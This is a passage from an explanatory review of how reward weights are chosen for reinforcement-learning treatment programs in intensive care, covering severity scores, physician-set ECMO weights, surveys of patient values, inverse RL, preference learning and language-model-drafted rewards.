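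In *medR*, a language model wrote the reward. Xu and colleagues print a sample for ventilation, with comments that cite normal ranges and "clinical knowledge". The comments describe higher oxygen saturation as always better, whereas IntelliLung's clinicians set a safe range of 88–96%, so a reading of 99% is excellent under the *medR* reward but earns nothing under IntelliLung's. The comments also describe lower carbon dioxide as better, although a level below the normal 35–45 mmHg usually means that the patient is breathing too much. For measurements with an ideal middle value, the code bases the tolerance on the spread in the data, roughly the range that covers the middle half of readings. The score therefore drops more slowly for deviations that are common among ICU patients, even though these can be dangerous.

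| Study | Who chose the weights | Procedure | Disagreement recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues (AI Clinician) | The research team, which included intensive care doctors | Rewarded survival only, so every other goal has a weight of zero | No |
| Raghu and colleagues | The research team | Tried several sets of constants | No |
| *The Health Gym* | Raghu's team | Copied an earlier reward | No |
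| Parbhoo and colleagues (sepsis) | Clinical colleagues recommended the type of cost | Fitted a model to deaths in hospital | No |
| Prasad and colleagues | Not stated; clinicians supplied the limits | Not stated | No, though they note that opinions on weaning differ |
| Kondrup and colleagues (DeepVent) | The research team | Adopted APACHE II and removed three measurements | No |
| *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* | DeepVent's team | Copied an earlier reward | No |
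| Yousuf and colleagues (IntelliLung) | Experts from several hospitals, according to the later summary | Agreement among experts; optimisation for the weight of ventilator-free days | No |
| *medDreamer* (sepsis) | "Clinicians" | Not stated | No |
| Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues (ECMO, described below) | Physicians for vital signs and blood tests; not stated for brain injury | Asked physicians for ranges and weights | No |

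### Points from severity scores and trials

SOFA and APACHE II bring clinical judgment into a reward indirectly, but the doctors who created these scores were not deciding how to weigh one treatment goal against another.

A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine drew up SOFA at a consensus meeting in 1994 and published it two years later. The group wanted a simple description of how organ failure develops over a stay, and stressed that the score was not meant to predict death. Its members gave every organ system the same range of points and settled the cut-offs by discussion. Equal points make the score easy to use at the bedside, but in a reward they also determine how much a change in one organ system counts relative to a change in another. A fall in platelets from 110 to 90 billion per litre adds one point, as does a fall from 13 to 12 on the Glasgow Coma Scale.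 A SOFA reward therefore penalises the two changes equally, though few families would consider them equally bad.

William Knaus and colleagues published APACHE II in 1985 to compare groups of patients by how ill they were on arrival. The score uses the worst reading of each of 12 measurements in the first 24 hours, along with age and long-term illness. Most measurements earn 0 to 4 points. A panel of clinicians had assigned most of these points by judgment for an earlier version. Knaus and colleagues then compared total scores with deaths in 5,815 admissions to 13 hospitals. Even if the total predicts deaths well in large groups, a point for one measurement can carry a very different risk from a point for another. Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a treatment which lowers the score saves lives.

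Kondrup and colleagues chose APACHE II because ICUs use it widely and because they wanted a reward that would work for many conditions without specialist knowledge of each. They don't describe consulting clinicians. They recalculated the score every four hours, although its creators had designed it for the first day. They also removed three measurements, including breathing rate and oxygen, even though the reward was for ventilator settings. They argued that this did no harm because each measurement contributes independently to the total. Removing measurements leaves the points for the others unchanged but increases their share of the total. Leaving aside the extra points for acute kidney failure, consciousness rose from 12 of 56 points (21%) to 12 of 44 (27%).

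Ventilator-free days is a measure from clinical trials, and Yousuf and colleagues kept the trials' usual limit of 28 or 30 days. That limit also determines how much a death counts, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

### Eight weights for children on ECMO

Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, asked physicians for reward weights. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung outside the body. Doctors use it for children whose heart or lungs are failing, aiming to keep the child stable and prevent brain injury. The team had more than 6,000 hours of records from 78 children, whose mean age was 4.7 years. Every hour, their program advises whether to raise, lower or keep each of four settings: the blood flow through the circuit,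 the flow and concentration of oxygen in the artificial lung, and the oxygen from the ventilator.

The physicians supplied a target range and an importance weight for each measurement:

| Measurement | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Normal for age | 2.0 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | 35–45 mmHg | 2.0 |
| Lactate | Below 2 mmol/L | 2.0 |
| Heart rate | Normal for age | 1.5 |
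| Oxygen saturation from a skin sensor | 92–100% | 1.5 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 80–150 mmHg | 1.5 |
| Arterial pH | 7.30–7.45 | 1.5 |
| Oxygen saturation in the brain | 60–95% | 1.5 |

A stability score is the negative of the weighted sum of each measurement's distance from its target. The hourly reward is the change in this score, plus a separate term for brain injury. As in DeepVent's reward, the penalty when a brief problem begins is therefore largely cancelled by the reward when it resolves.

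Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues do not report how many physicians they asked, how they worded the question, how they combined the answers or whether the physicians disagreed. They also do not say whether the physicians were among the paper's nine authors. They describe the weights as belonging to clinical categories, but blood pressure and heart rate, which both concern the circulation, have different weights.

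The way a team combines clinicians' answers can change which treatment a program recommends. In the introduction's example, treatment A was the better choice if a complication counted for less than 0.133 of a death, and treatment B if it counted for more. Suppose five clinicians give weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40. Four of them would choose A. The program would also recommend A if it used the median weight, 0.10, but it would recommend B if it used the mean, 0.154.

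The physicians' weights also matter less than they appear to. The largest is only a third higher than the smallest, while the scale on which the team measures each distance from the target could change the balance many times over. For example, if a child had an oxygen pressure of 60 mmHg and a pH of 7.20, both weighted 1.5, oxygen would be 20 below its target in ordinary units and add 30 points to the penalty, while pH would be 0.10 below and add 0.15. If the team instead divided each distance by the width of its target range, oxygen would add 0.43 and pH 1.0. The paper does not give the scale. Estimated returns between −4.3 and −0.2 suggest that the team did rescale the measurements, but a physician who answered "1.5" for both could not have known which would count for more.

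The team does not name anyone as the source of the brain injury points, which are among the largest numbers in a reward that has no term for death. The team used a Neurologic Injury Score and treated results of 8 or above as injury. The first such result subtracts 5 points, and a return to normal adds 5. Each further result that shows injury subtracts between 5 and 10, depending on how much the score has worsened. More frequent testing can therefore increase the penalty for the same injury. A child with four abnormal results loses at least 20 points, while a child with the same injury and only two tests may lose 10.

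When the program trained to maximize this reward was unrestricted, its choices differed from the clinicians' recorded choices 68% of the time. The team attributes this mainly to inflated Q-values for rarely used settings, a known weakness of offline RL. It may also be that clinicians weigh these measurements differently at the bedside than when a researcher asks them for numbers. A version that had to stay closer to past practice differed 20% of the time. The team tested three levels of this restriction but only one set of weights.

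### What people answer when asked for weights

Patients and professionals can weight the same outcomes very differently. Stolker, Spertus and colleagues (2014), in *Rethinking Composite End Points in Clinical Trials*, asked 785 heart patients and 164 trial investigators to divide 25 points among five events. On average, patients gave a heart attack 1.12 times the weight of death and a stroke 1.08 times. The investigators gave them 0.63 and 0.53 times the weight of death.

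Taken literally, the patients' answers mean that preventing one heart attack justifies slightly more than one extra death. The average patient seems unlikely to accept that exchange, although some people fear a disabling stroke more than dying. Many patients probably answered a different question, such as which event worried them most. Designers who used the points as weights would build that misunderstanding into the reward.

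The COVID-19 survey *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials* used a best-worst scale, in which people pick the most and least important outcomes from a list. Scores could run from 1 to 9:

| Group | Death | Respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and families | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Public | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Health professionals | 9.0 | 9.0 |

(The confidence interval for the patients' second score runs from 6.6 to 7.4, so the true figure is probably about 7.0.) All three groups rated these two outcomes highest, which helps investigators decide what a trial should measure. But the scores would be absurd as weights, because a program using the professionals' answers would count one case of respiratory failure as heavily as one death, and would count a patient who died of respiratory failure twice.

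Expert panels have also agreed on what to measure without setting weights. In the Delphi method, panel members rate items over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they rate again. *A Core Outcome Set for Critical Care Ventilation Trials* (Blackwood and colleagues, 2019) used this method to choose six outcomes: death, time on the ventilator, extubation, reintubation, length of stay and quality of life. Investigators who report these outcomes separately don't need to weigh them against each other. A designer could use the list to decide what a reward should include, but the panel did not say how many reintubations are as bad as one death.

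Some studies ask people to compare states of health with death. For *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses* (2016), Rubin, Buehler and Halpern interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or over. About two-thirds rated depending on a breathing machine to stay alive as equal to death or worse. For a patient who holds that view and would stay dependent on the machine, a reward of +100 for survival has the wrong sign.

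Averages can look much more favourable. In a time trade-off, people say how much life they would give up in return for perfect health. *Cost-effectiveness of recommended nurse staffing levels for short-stay skilled nursing facility patients* cites results from SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients. On the third day in hospital, the mean score was 0.73, where 0 stands for death and 1 for perfect health. On average, patients valued a year in that condition as much as nearly nine months in perfect health. Two months after the hospital stay, the mean was 0.79. Unlike an importance score, this is an exchange rate between length of life and health, and designers could use it to value survivors' health. But a mean of 0.73 can include patients who would give up almost no time and others who would rather die.

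Answers also depend on the situation that people imagine. *Does context matter?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between descriptions of health. The researchers then calculated what share of all possible states each group considered worse than death, both without any context and for someone with three months to live and limited support:

| Country | No context | Three months to live, limited support |
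|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |

The share at least doubled in every country, and when no context was given, it was nearly three times as high in Australia as in Ireland. A team that took its weights from such a survey would have to decide which country and scenario best match a patient with septic shock.

Calling a state worse than death is also different from refusing treatment. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* (2012) reports that even physicians have rated a persistent vegetative state as worse than death, but warns against taking such ratings literally when deciding whether to withdraw life support. People may be expressing horror at the condition. Preferences may also change as an illness develops. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (2025),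 a systematic review of this question, found 25 studies, but 11 of them dealt with advanced cancer and are an uncertain guide to the preferences of people who fell critically ill a day ago.

Intensive care staff disagree too. Cook, Guyatt and colleagues (1995) gave 12 case descriptions to 1,361 doctors and nurses in Canadian ICUs and asked how far treatment should go, from comfort care alone to every available measure. More than half of them chose the same level in only one case. In eight cases, over 10% chose one extreme and over 10% chose the other. The survey is three decades old and practice has changed since, but disagreement on that scale would make it risky to ask two or three colleagues for weights, because a team that asked different colleagues could easily end up with a different program.

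### The patient's own values

Even a perfect survey would produce a single set of weights, which a particular patient may not share. Rosalind McDougall raised this objection in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. McDougall argues that software that ranks treatments by how long patients can expect to live puts one value ahead of all others before the patient has said what matters to them. Someone who would prefer a shorter life with less suffering then has to argue against the ranking. McDougall wants designers to make such software "value-flexible", so that each patient's priorities can shape the ranking.

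Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about diagnosis in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*. A program that answers "disease" or "no disease" needs a probability threshold, which depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Patients differ on this, so the manufacturer's built-in threshold will be wrong for some of them even if the program's probabilities are perfect. The weights in an RL reward raise the same problem at every step of treatment.

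The usual reply is that the software only advises, and a clinician who knows the patient can decide against its recommendation. Yousuf and colleagues take this position for IntelliLung. They write that the treating physician keeps full agency and responsibility, though they concede that the advice may still bias decisions.

How well this reply works depends on what the clinician sees. If complications have a weight of 0.2 and the program displays only the scores for treatments A and B, the doctor sees 0.74 and 0.75. Even if the patient has told her doctor that she would risk almost anything to live, the doctor cannot tell from these scores that A is the treatment for her, because the program has already merged survival and complications. If the screen showed 80% survival with 30% complications for A, and 78% with 15% for B, the doctor could easily apply the patient's values. Many programs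 in this field recommend a dose or a setting, and their Q-values do not separate the goals.

The reply also depends on a clinician reviewing each recommendation. IntelliLung can issue hourly recommendations for six settings, and nobody will reconsider a patient's values 24 times a day. Kondrup and colleagues expect DeepVent to begin as advice that physicians can reject and then move "naturally" to full automation, which would leave no clinician to make the correction.

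Clinicians also bring their own values to treatment decisions, and the Canadian survey suggests that a patient's treatment can depend heavily on who is on duty. An advantage of fixed weights is that a hospital could publish, debate and change them, which it cannot do with the private judgments of its staff. This advantage is lost when a team does not report its weights, as with the seven constants in the weaning program.

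Liu and colleagues suggest using the patient's preferences to choose which program the team consults. One program might aim for survival and another for good brain function. Many ICU patients are sedated or too ill to answer, so relatives would often have to choose for them. The choice would also cover only the main goal, since the designers would already have set the relative weights of lactate, blood pressure and days on the ventilator within each program.

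## Can the weights be learned from clinicians' decisions, comparisons or notes?

Few clinicians could say how many complications are as bad as one death, but their daily decisions depend on the answer. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the weights from clinicians' decisions, their judgments of which of two patients fared better, and their discharge summaries. The designers still decide what the program can take into account, and clinicians' decisions and notes also reflect many things other than their values.

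### From decisions to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the usual calculation backwards. Ordinary RL starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. IRL starts with recorded decisions and looks for a reward that would make them the best ones. Designers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r = w1 f1 + w2 f2 + ... + wn fn

The designers choose the features, such as "the patient is on the ventilator" or "the heart rate is in range", and the algorithm finds the weights.

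The two treatments from the introduction show how a weight can be inferred from clinicians' decisions. With treatment A, 80% of patients survive and 30% have a complication. With B, 78% survive and 15% have a complication. If clinicians always choose A, they must count a complication as less than 0.133 of a death. Suppose they also turn down a treatment that would save one more life per hundred patients but cause 20 more complications. The weight must then be above 0.05, so these clinicians count one death as between 7.5 and 20 complications.

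Real clinicians are less consistent than this. *Bayesian IRL* therefore assumes only that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. The probability that they choose action a is:

P(a) = exp(α × Q(a)) / sum of exp(α × Q) over all the possible actions

Here α measures how consistent they are. At α = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the action with the highest Q-value. The algorithm searches for weights as follows:

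1. Start with any set of weights and use ordinary RL to find the Q-values.
2. Calculate how probable the recorded decisions are with those Q-values.
3. Change the weights slightly, and repeat the first two steps.
4. Keep the new weights if they make the decisions more probable. If they make them less probable, keep them only some of the time, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Continue until the search settles around one set of weights.

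The estimated weight depends on α as well as on the decisions. Suppose clinicians chose A for 60 of 100 similar patients. With α = 50, the best-fitting weight for a complication is 0.079, so one death counts as much as about 13 complications. It counts as much as 40 complications with α = 25, and 9 with α = 100. Decisions between many different pairs of treatments would help to separate clinicians' inconsistency from their values.

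### Weaning and sedation

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used IRL to find values for the seven constants in the reward of Prasad's weaning program. They fitted the weights on 566 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol, and tested them on another 141. Like Prasad's program, theirs decides on ventilation and the level of sedation every ten minutes.

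The team first tried an older method, apprenticeship learning, which adjusts the weights until the program's average total for each feature matches the clinicians'. The program never settled on a policy. Yu and colleagues attributed this to features that depend on how long patients stay in the ICU and how often they are intubated. Both vary with the patient's circumstances, the shortage of ICU beds and the doctor's personal preferences, so they could not separate expert care from other care. The team then switched to Bayesian IRL, which produced these weights:

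| Constant | What it applies to | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Vital signs within range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| C2 | Abrupt changes in vital signs | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| C3 | Coming off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| C4 | Staying off | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| C5 | Missed extubation criteria | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| C6 | Staying on | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C7 | Going back on | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| | Share of doctors' decisions matched | 53.5% | 53.9% |

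Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and shorter ventilation. However, a program with seven equal weights matched the doctors' decisions almost as often, even though the ratio of C6 to C7 is 1 in the equal-weights column and 14 in the other. Programs with three random sets of weights matched only 14–24% of decisions. The records could therefore rule out some rewards, but they could hardly distinguish the learned weights from equal ones.

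The learned weights are also hard to believe as clinicians' values. C6 and C7 each apply to a yes-or-no event, so their sizes can be compared. If C6 is a penalty, as the team describes it, then ten more minutes on the ventilator count 14 times as much as having to put the breathing tube back in, which would favor extubating almost any patient.

The sign of C6 in the formula could reverse the conclusion about shorter ventilation. As printed, the formula adds C6 for every step on the ventilator, and the team kept all the weights between 0 and 1, so a weight of 0.28 would reward keeping the patient on. The plus sign may be only a printing error. But in all three random sets, C6 was smaller than C4, the reward for staying off, and those programs matched fewer than half of the doctors' ventilation decisions. In the two sets that matched well, C6 was at least as large as C4. This pattern would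 be expected if C6 acted as a reward, because programs with a small C6 would take patients off too readily. The large learned weight would then mean that doctors were in no hurry to extubate.

The program agreed with doctors on 99.7% of ventilation decisions and 54.2% of propofol levels, for an overall match of 53.9%. The ventilation figure is less impressive than it looks, because patients rarely go on or off the ventilator. If a patient comes off once in three days, which is 432 ten-minute steps, a rule that always repeats the previous setting is right in 431 of them.

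For propofol, the program matched doctors' doses least often where care had gone well. It matched 44.5% of doses for patients who were intubated once and passed their breathing trials, which the team classed as expert care, and 63.4% for patients intubated more than once. The learned weights therefore describe the expert care a hospital would want to copy less accurately than the care of patients who were intubated repeatedly. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer.

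### Why many rewards fit the same decisions

Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, because even a perfect record of optimal decisions would fit infinitely many rewards. If every weight is zero, all decisions are equally good, so any record fits. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential-based shaping.

Fixing the scale of the weights solves only part of the problem. If every treatment that lowers lactate also raises blood pressure, a clinician's choices can't show which effect they wanted. Most recorded decisions also reveal little about the weights, because any sensible weights would lead to the same choice. For example, keeping a patient on the ventilator when they are obviously too ill to extubate doesn't show how a doctor weighs reintubation against ventilator time. Close decisions are more informative, but a database doesn't mark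 which decisions were close.

### Habits, protocols and full wards

IRL explains decisions using only the features in the reward, so it can attribute the effects of other influences to clinicians' values. Suppose a patient is ready to come off the ventilator at ten in the evening, but the team waits until after the morning round to extubate. If the delay doesn't make extubation safer, the algorithm can explain it only by giving ventilator time little or no penalty. If doctors at another hospital extubate early because the ward is full and the next patient is waiting, the algorithm would infer that they care a great deal about ventilator time. Yet both groups of doctors might give the same answer if asked how important it is to avoid an extra night on the ventilator.

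Differences between hospitals' rules cause a similar problem. The extubation criteria in Yu and colleagues' reward came from the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, but the decisions came from Boston. A Boston doctor who followed different criteria would appear to give little weight to Pennsylvania's. This may be one reason the learned weight for missed criteria was only 0.08.

Weights inferred from clinicians' decisions can also reflect their mistakes rather than their values. A doctor who gives a lot of fluid in the false belief that it protects the kidneys will seem not to mind fluid overload. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* objects more generally that IRL assumes clinicians act almost optimally, even though their expertise and their hospitals' protocols vary.

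In the later sepsis study, Yu and Huang combined IRL with a search for measurements that predict death. Their hourly reward is a weighted sum of changes in up to six measurements: SOFA, a shorter version of SOFA, blood pressure, lactate, oxygen pressure in the blood and clotting time. The search supplied the last two, and Bayesian IRL inferred the weights from doctors' decisions while the program learned its doses of fluid and vasopressor. Clotting time may predict death well, but if doctors pay little attention to it when choosing a fluid dose, their decisions contain almost no information about its weight.

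The designers' formula also limited what the weights could express. Each change passes through the tanh function, which levels off for large values. If oxygen pressure enters in its usual units, a rise of 3 mmHg scores 0.995 and a rise of 30 mmHg scores 1.000. No weight could then reflect that clinicians care more about the larger rise.

Yu and Huang report that their learned policy would reduce mortality by a large margin compared with clinicians' treatment. If so, clinicians' decisions were far from optimal under any reward that gives survival much weight, and there was no good reason to use IRL to infer their goals from those decisions. Clinicians may have the right goals but misjudge the drugs' effects, in which case the algorithm would have built their misjudgments into the weights.

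### Admissible rewards

Past decisions may be more useful for ruling out bad rewards than for finding the right one. Niranjani Prasad, who led the weaning study, developed this idea with Barbara Engelhardt and Finale Doshi-Velez in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), again using ventilator weaning as a clinical example. A reward is *admissible* if the policies it leads to do not differ too much in performance from past practice and the records allow a confident estimate of how well those policies would do.

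Suppose clinicians always use treatment A, and the team accepts only weights for which the best policy beats the clinicians' policy by at most 0.01 on the reward. Treatment B beats A by 0.15w − 0.02, where w is the weight, so any weight up to 0.2 is allowed. With a weight of 0.15, the program would recommend B, a modest departure from practice. The limit rules out a weight of 0.5, because clinicians would then appear to be making a serious mistake with every patient.

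This test gives a range of weights, so someone still has to choose among them. It also assumes that standard practice is roughly right. Before the ARDS Network trial, many doctors gave breaths much larger than 6 millilitres per kilogram. A reward that correctly accounted for the harm from these breaths might have failed the test.

### Asking which patient did better

Researchers can also ask clinicians directly which of two options they prefer. *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* explains that people find this easier and more intuitive than giving one option an absolute score. In *preference learning*, an algorithm looks for a reward that agrees with many such choices.

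The usual model is the Bradley-Terry formula. If R1 and R2 are the total rewards for two patients' courses of treatment, the probability that a clinician prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when the first is 1 point higher, and 95% when the first is 3 points higher.

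Suppose ten intensivists compare some invented patients, all of whom survive:

| First patient | Second patient | Prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days on the ventilator | 8 days on the ventilator | 9 of 10 |
| 6 days, no reintubation | 4 days, one reintubation | 7 of 10 |

The probability in the first comparison is 90% only if the two extra days subtract ln(9/1) = 2.20 points, or 1.10 points per day. In the second comparison, the reintubation must subtract ln(7/3) = 0.85 points more than two days on the ventilator do, or 3.04 points in total. One reintubation is therefore as bad as about 2.8 days of ventilation, although none of the ten had to state that figure.

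The result is sensitive to careless answers. If only six of the ten had preferred the shorter stay in the first comparison, the penalty would be 0.20 points for a day and 1.25 for a reintubation. A reintubation would then count as much as 6.2 days, even though nobody had changed their mind about reintubation.

The formula also treats disagreement as uncertainty. If seven of ten intensivists prefer the first patient's course, all ten may have found the choice close, or seven may be sure that a reintubation is worse than two days on the ventilator and three equally sure that it isn't. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, but in the second it is a compromise that matches none of their views. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know how often the intensivists agree with each other and how often each gives the same answer when asked again.

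### VentPilot

VentPilot uses intensivists' preferences in offline RL to recommend ventilator settings. Lee and colleagues, from Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions, published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, discusses the study in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The team developed the system on data from 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of another 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Bihorac does not say how many intensivists gave their preferences, what they compared or how much they agreed. Without those details, we can't tell whether the reward reflects the preferences of intensivists in general or only those of a few colleagues.

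Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, in an analysis that weighted patients to make the comparison fairer. These are only associations, because no doctor treated these patients on VentPilot's advice, and doctors may find it easier to keep to the recommended settings when a patient is recovering well. Nonalgorithmic also points out that a doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change the database recorded poorly, and no adjustment can correct for that.

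The size of the Seoul figure is a reason for caution. Under policy A in the ventilator-free-day example, 30% of patients died and survivors needed 8 days of ventilation. To gain 5.0 ventilator-free days per patient without preventing any deaths, survivors would have to come off the ventilator after about one day. To gain them from survival alone, the policy would have to prevent 25 of the 30 deaths per hundred patients. In the ARDS Network trial, halving the size of each breath prevented about nine deaths per hundred patients. A large part of the difference in Seoul therefore probably reflects which patients were easier to treat.

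The team also estimated that VentPilot's policy would earn a higher return than the clinicians'. That estimate uses the study's own reward, which gives the policy the usual advantage over doctors who were not trying to maximise it. Neither result shows how much the preferences contributed. Comparing a program trained with the intensivists' preferences to one trained without them would test this more directly.

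Patients can also state preferences, which may conflict with their doctors'. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, describes several statistical methods that balance outcomes according to each patient's priorities, but argues that these methods cannot represent disagreement between patients and clinicians. Its simulation includes conflicting answers from both groups. This can show how an algorithm handles such a conflict, but not what real patients and doctors disagree about or whose answer should count for more.

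### Learning from discharge summaries

Comparisons take up clinicians' time, whereas hospitals already have a written account of almost every stay. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Feng and co-workers used these accounts to build a sepsis reward. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each patient's discharge summary and gave the hospital course a score from 1 to 5:

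| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting problems, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. The researchers then paired patients with different scores and labelled the one with the higher score as preferred. A neural network assigned a reward to every four-hour step, based on the patient's condition and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers trained the network with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula so that patients with higher scores tended to have higher total rewards.

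Each pair's weight was the difference in scores multiplied by the two relevance ratings, so pairs with clear differences and relevant summaries counted for more. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 1 and both ratings 0.9 had a weight of 3.24, while a pair with scores of 5 and 4 and both ratings 0.5 had a weight of 0.25.

The learned reward tracked recovery better than a reward for survival alone. Its correlation with days free of organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward, though its correlation with death was slightly weaker (−0.57 compared with −0.64). When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the network, all the correlations fell below 0.12 in size, so the summaries do contain information about how patients fared. The learned reward correlated most strongly (0.59) with where patients went after discharge, partly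 because the language model had been told to take the destination into account.

Three clinicians checked the scores for 150 summaries. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). Part of this agreement was easy to achieve, because the summaries show whether the patient died, which is enough to separate scores 1 and 2 from the rest. More importantly, the clinicians used the same five definitions as the model, so the check shows that the model applies the definitions much as doctors would, but not that doctors or patients would rank the outcomes in this order.

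The order contains several disputable judgments. It ranks a death after long, unsuccessful treatment above a sudden one, although some families would prefer the opposite. It also ranks survival with permanent dependence on a ventilator above any death, a view that about two-thirds of the patients in Rubin's interviews did not share. The model is instructed to treat a move to hospice care, or a decision not to escalate treatment, as strongly favouring a score of 3. Care that respects a patient's choice of comfort over further treatment can therefore receive a lower score. The researchers decided which outcomes were better, but the reward also depends on the discharging doctor's account of the stay and on how the language model scores it.

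Another weakness is that the reward depends directly on the doses. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the network gave lower rewards for higher doses of fluid and vasopressors. The researchers consider this clinically plausible, and they may be right. But doctors give higher doses to patients who are doing badly, and those patients tend to have worse summaries, so the network could learn to penalise high doses even if they did no harm. When the reward is based only on survival, this bias affects the program's estimates of what treatment does, but here it can also distort the reward itself, and so the definition of good care.

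The summary also covers the whole hospital stay, while the program's record of each patient covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. An infection caught in the third week can lower the score, and the network has to attribute the drop to something in those 72 hours. Because the reward is a neural network with dozens of inputs, no one can read from it how many days of organ support are as bad as a death.

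### When a language model drafts the reward

Xu and colleagues wanted a reward that people could read, so in *medR* the language model writes it as computer code. The model first receives a list of the available measurements, with the average, spread, share of missing values, and correlations with death and with treatment for each. It selects the most important measurements and gives a reason for each. The team repeats this several times, keeps the measurements selected most often, and asks clinicians to check the selection and the reasons.

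Xu and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the repeated runs effectively simulate the knowledge of several clinicians. Clinicians have trained in different places and seen different patients, while every run uses the same model with the same training. If the model has learned a common error from medical texts, it may repeat the error in most of the runs, and voting will not remove it.

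The model then generates several candidate rewards, and the team ranks them by three correlations. The first measures how closely a reward follows survival and stable SOFA scores. The second favours rewards that give less credit when measurements are out of date, and the third favours improvement achieved with small doses. The procedure then picks the candidate on the Pareto frontier that is closest to an ideal score on all three. As in IntelliLung, someone has therefore decided how much a shortfall on one measure counts relative to a shortfall on another.

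As printed, the first measure gives credit for every step at which the SOFA score is close to its value on admission. A survivor whose score stays at 10 would earn full credit, while one who improves from 10 to 2 would lose most of the credit for stability. The text describes a penalty for *increases* in SOFA, so the formula is probably a misprint. If the code matches the formula, the selection favours rewards that assign high values to patients who don't get better.

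Xu and colleagues also judged the finished programs by how often they chose the treatment that clinicians had given to patients who survived. In sepsis, *medR* matched 27.7% of the combined fluid and vasopressor doses and the survival-only program matched 25.4%. This measure assumes that survivors received good care, which is close to the assumption behind IRL. Yet Xu and colleagues object to survival rewards because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment.

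Xu and colleagues also tested a simpler use of language models. They gave a model each patient's full record, including whether the patient survived, and had it divide 15 points of credit or blame among the steps. For dialysis doses, the resulting program agreed with clinicians 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.4% for *medR*. The researchers attribute this partly to hindsight, because a model told that the patient died will assign blame to decisions that were reasonable at the time. The same objection applies to discharge summaries, since the doctors who write them also know how the stay ended.

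In *medR*, the research team decided that the reward should favour stable measurements, recent data and low doses. The language model chose the weight of each measurement and turned these aims into a formula. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may carry over biases from its training data or from the wording of the instructions. The clinicians checked the choice of measurements, but a doctor can approve lactate and blood pressure as sensible measurements without knowing how many points each is worth in the code, or how much improvement offsets the penalty for a higher dose of norepinephrine.

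## Can the goals be kept apart instead?

Designers can keep a separate score for each goal and leave the trade-off until later, rather than fixing the weights in advance. Some programs show clinicians several treatments or let them adjust the weights. Others maximise survival subject to a limit on harm, or rank the goals in strict order. Someone must still make the trade-off, but it need not be the designer, and it may be easier to see.

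### Policies that no weight selects

Here are four invented policies for the same group of patients. Each policy's score is its survival percentage minus w points for each day in the ICU.

| Policy | Survival | Average stay | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1.25 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 12 days | 79.0 | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| Q | 79% | 8 days | 75.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 |
| R | 75% | 4 days | 73.0 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
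| S | 78% | 9 days | 73.5 | 66.75 | 60.0 |

Q has higher survival and a shorter stay than S, so nobody who cares only about these two goals has a reason to choose S over Q. This means Q *dominates* S. No policy dominates P, Q or R, so these three make up the Pareto frontier. On a graph with length of stay along the bottom and survival up the side, the frontier runs from R at the lower left, through Q, to P at the upper right.

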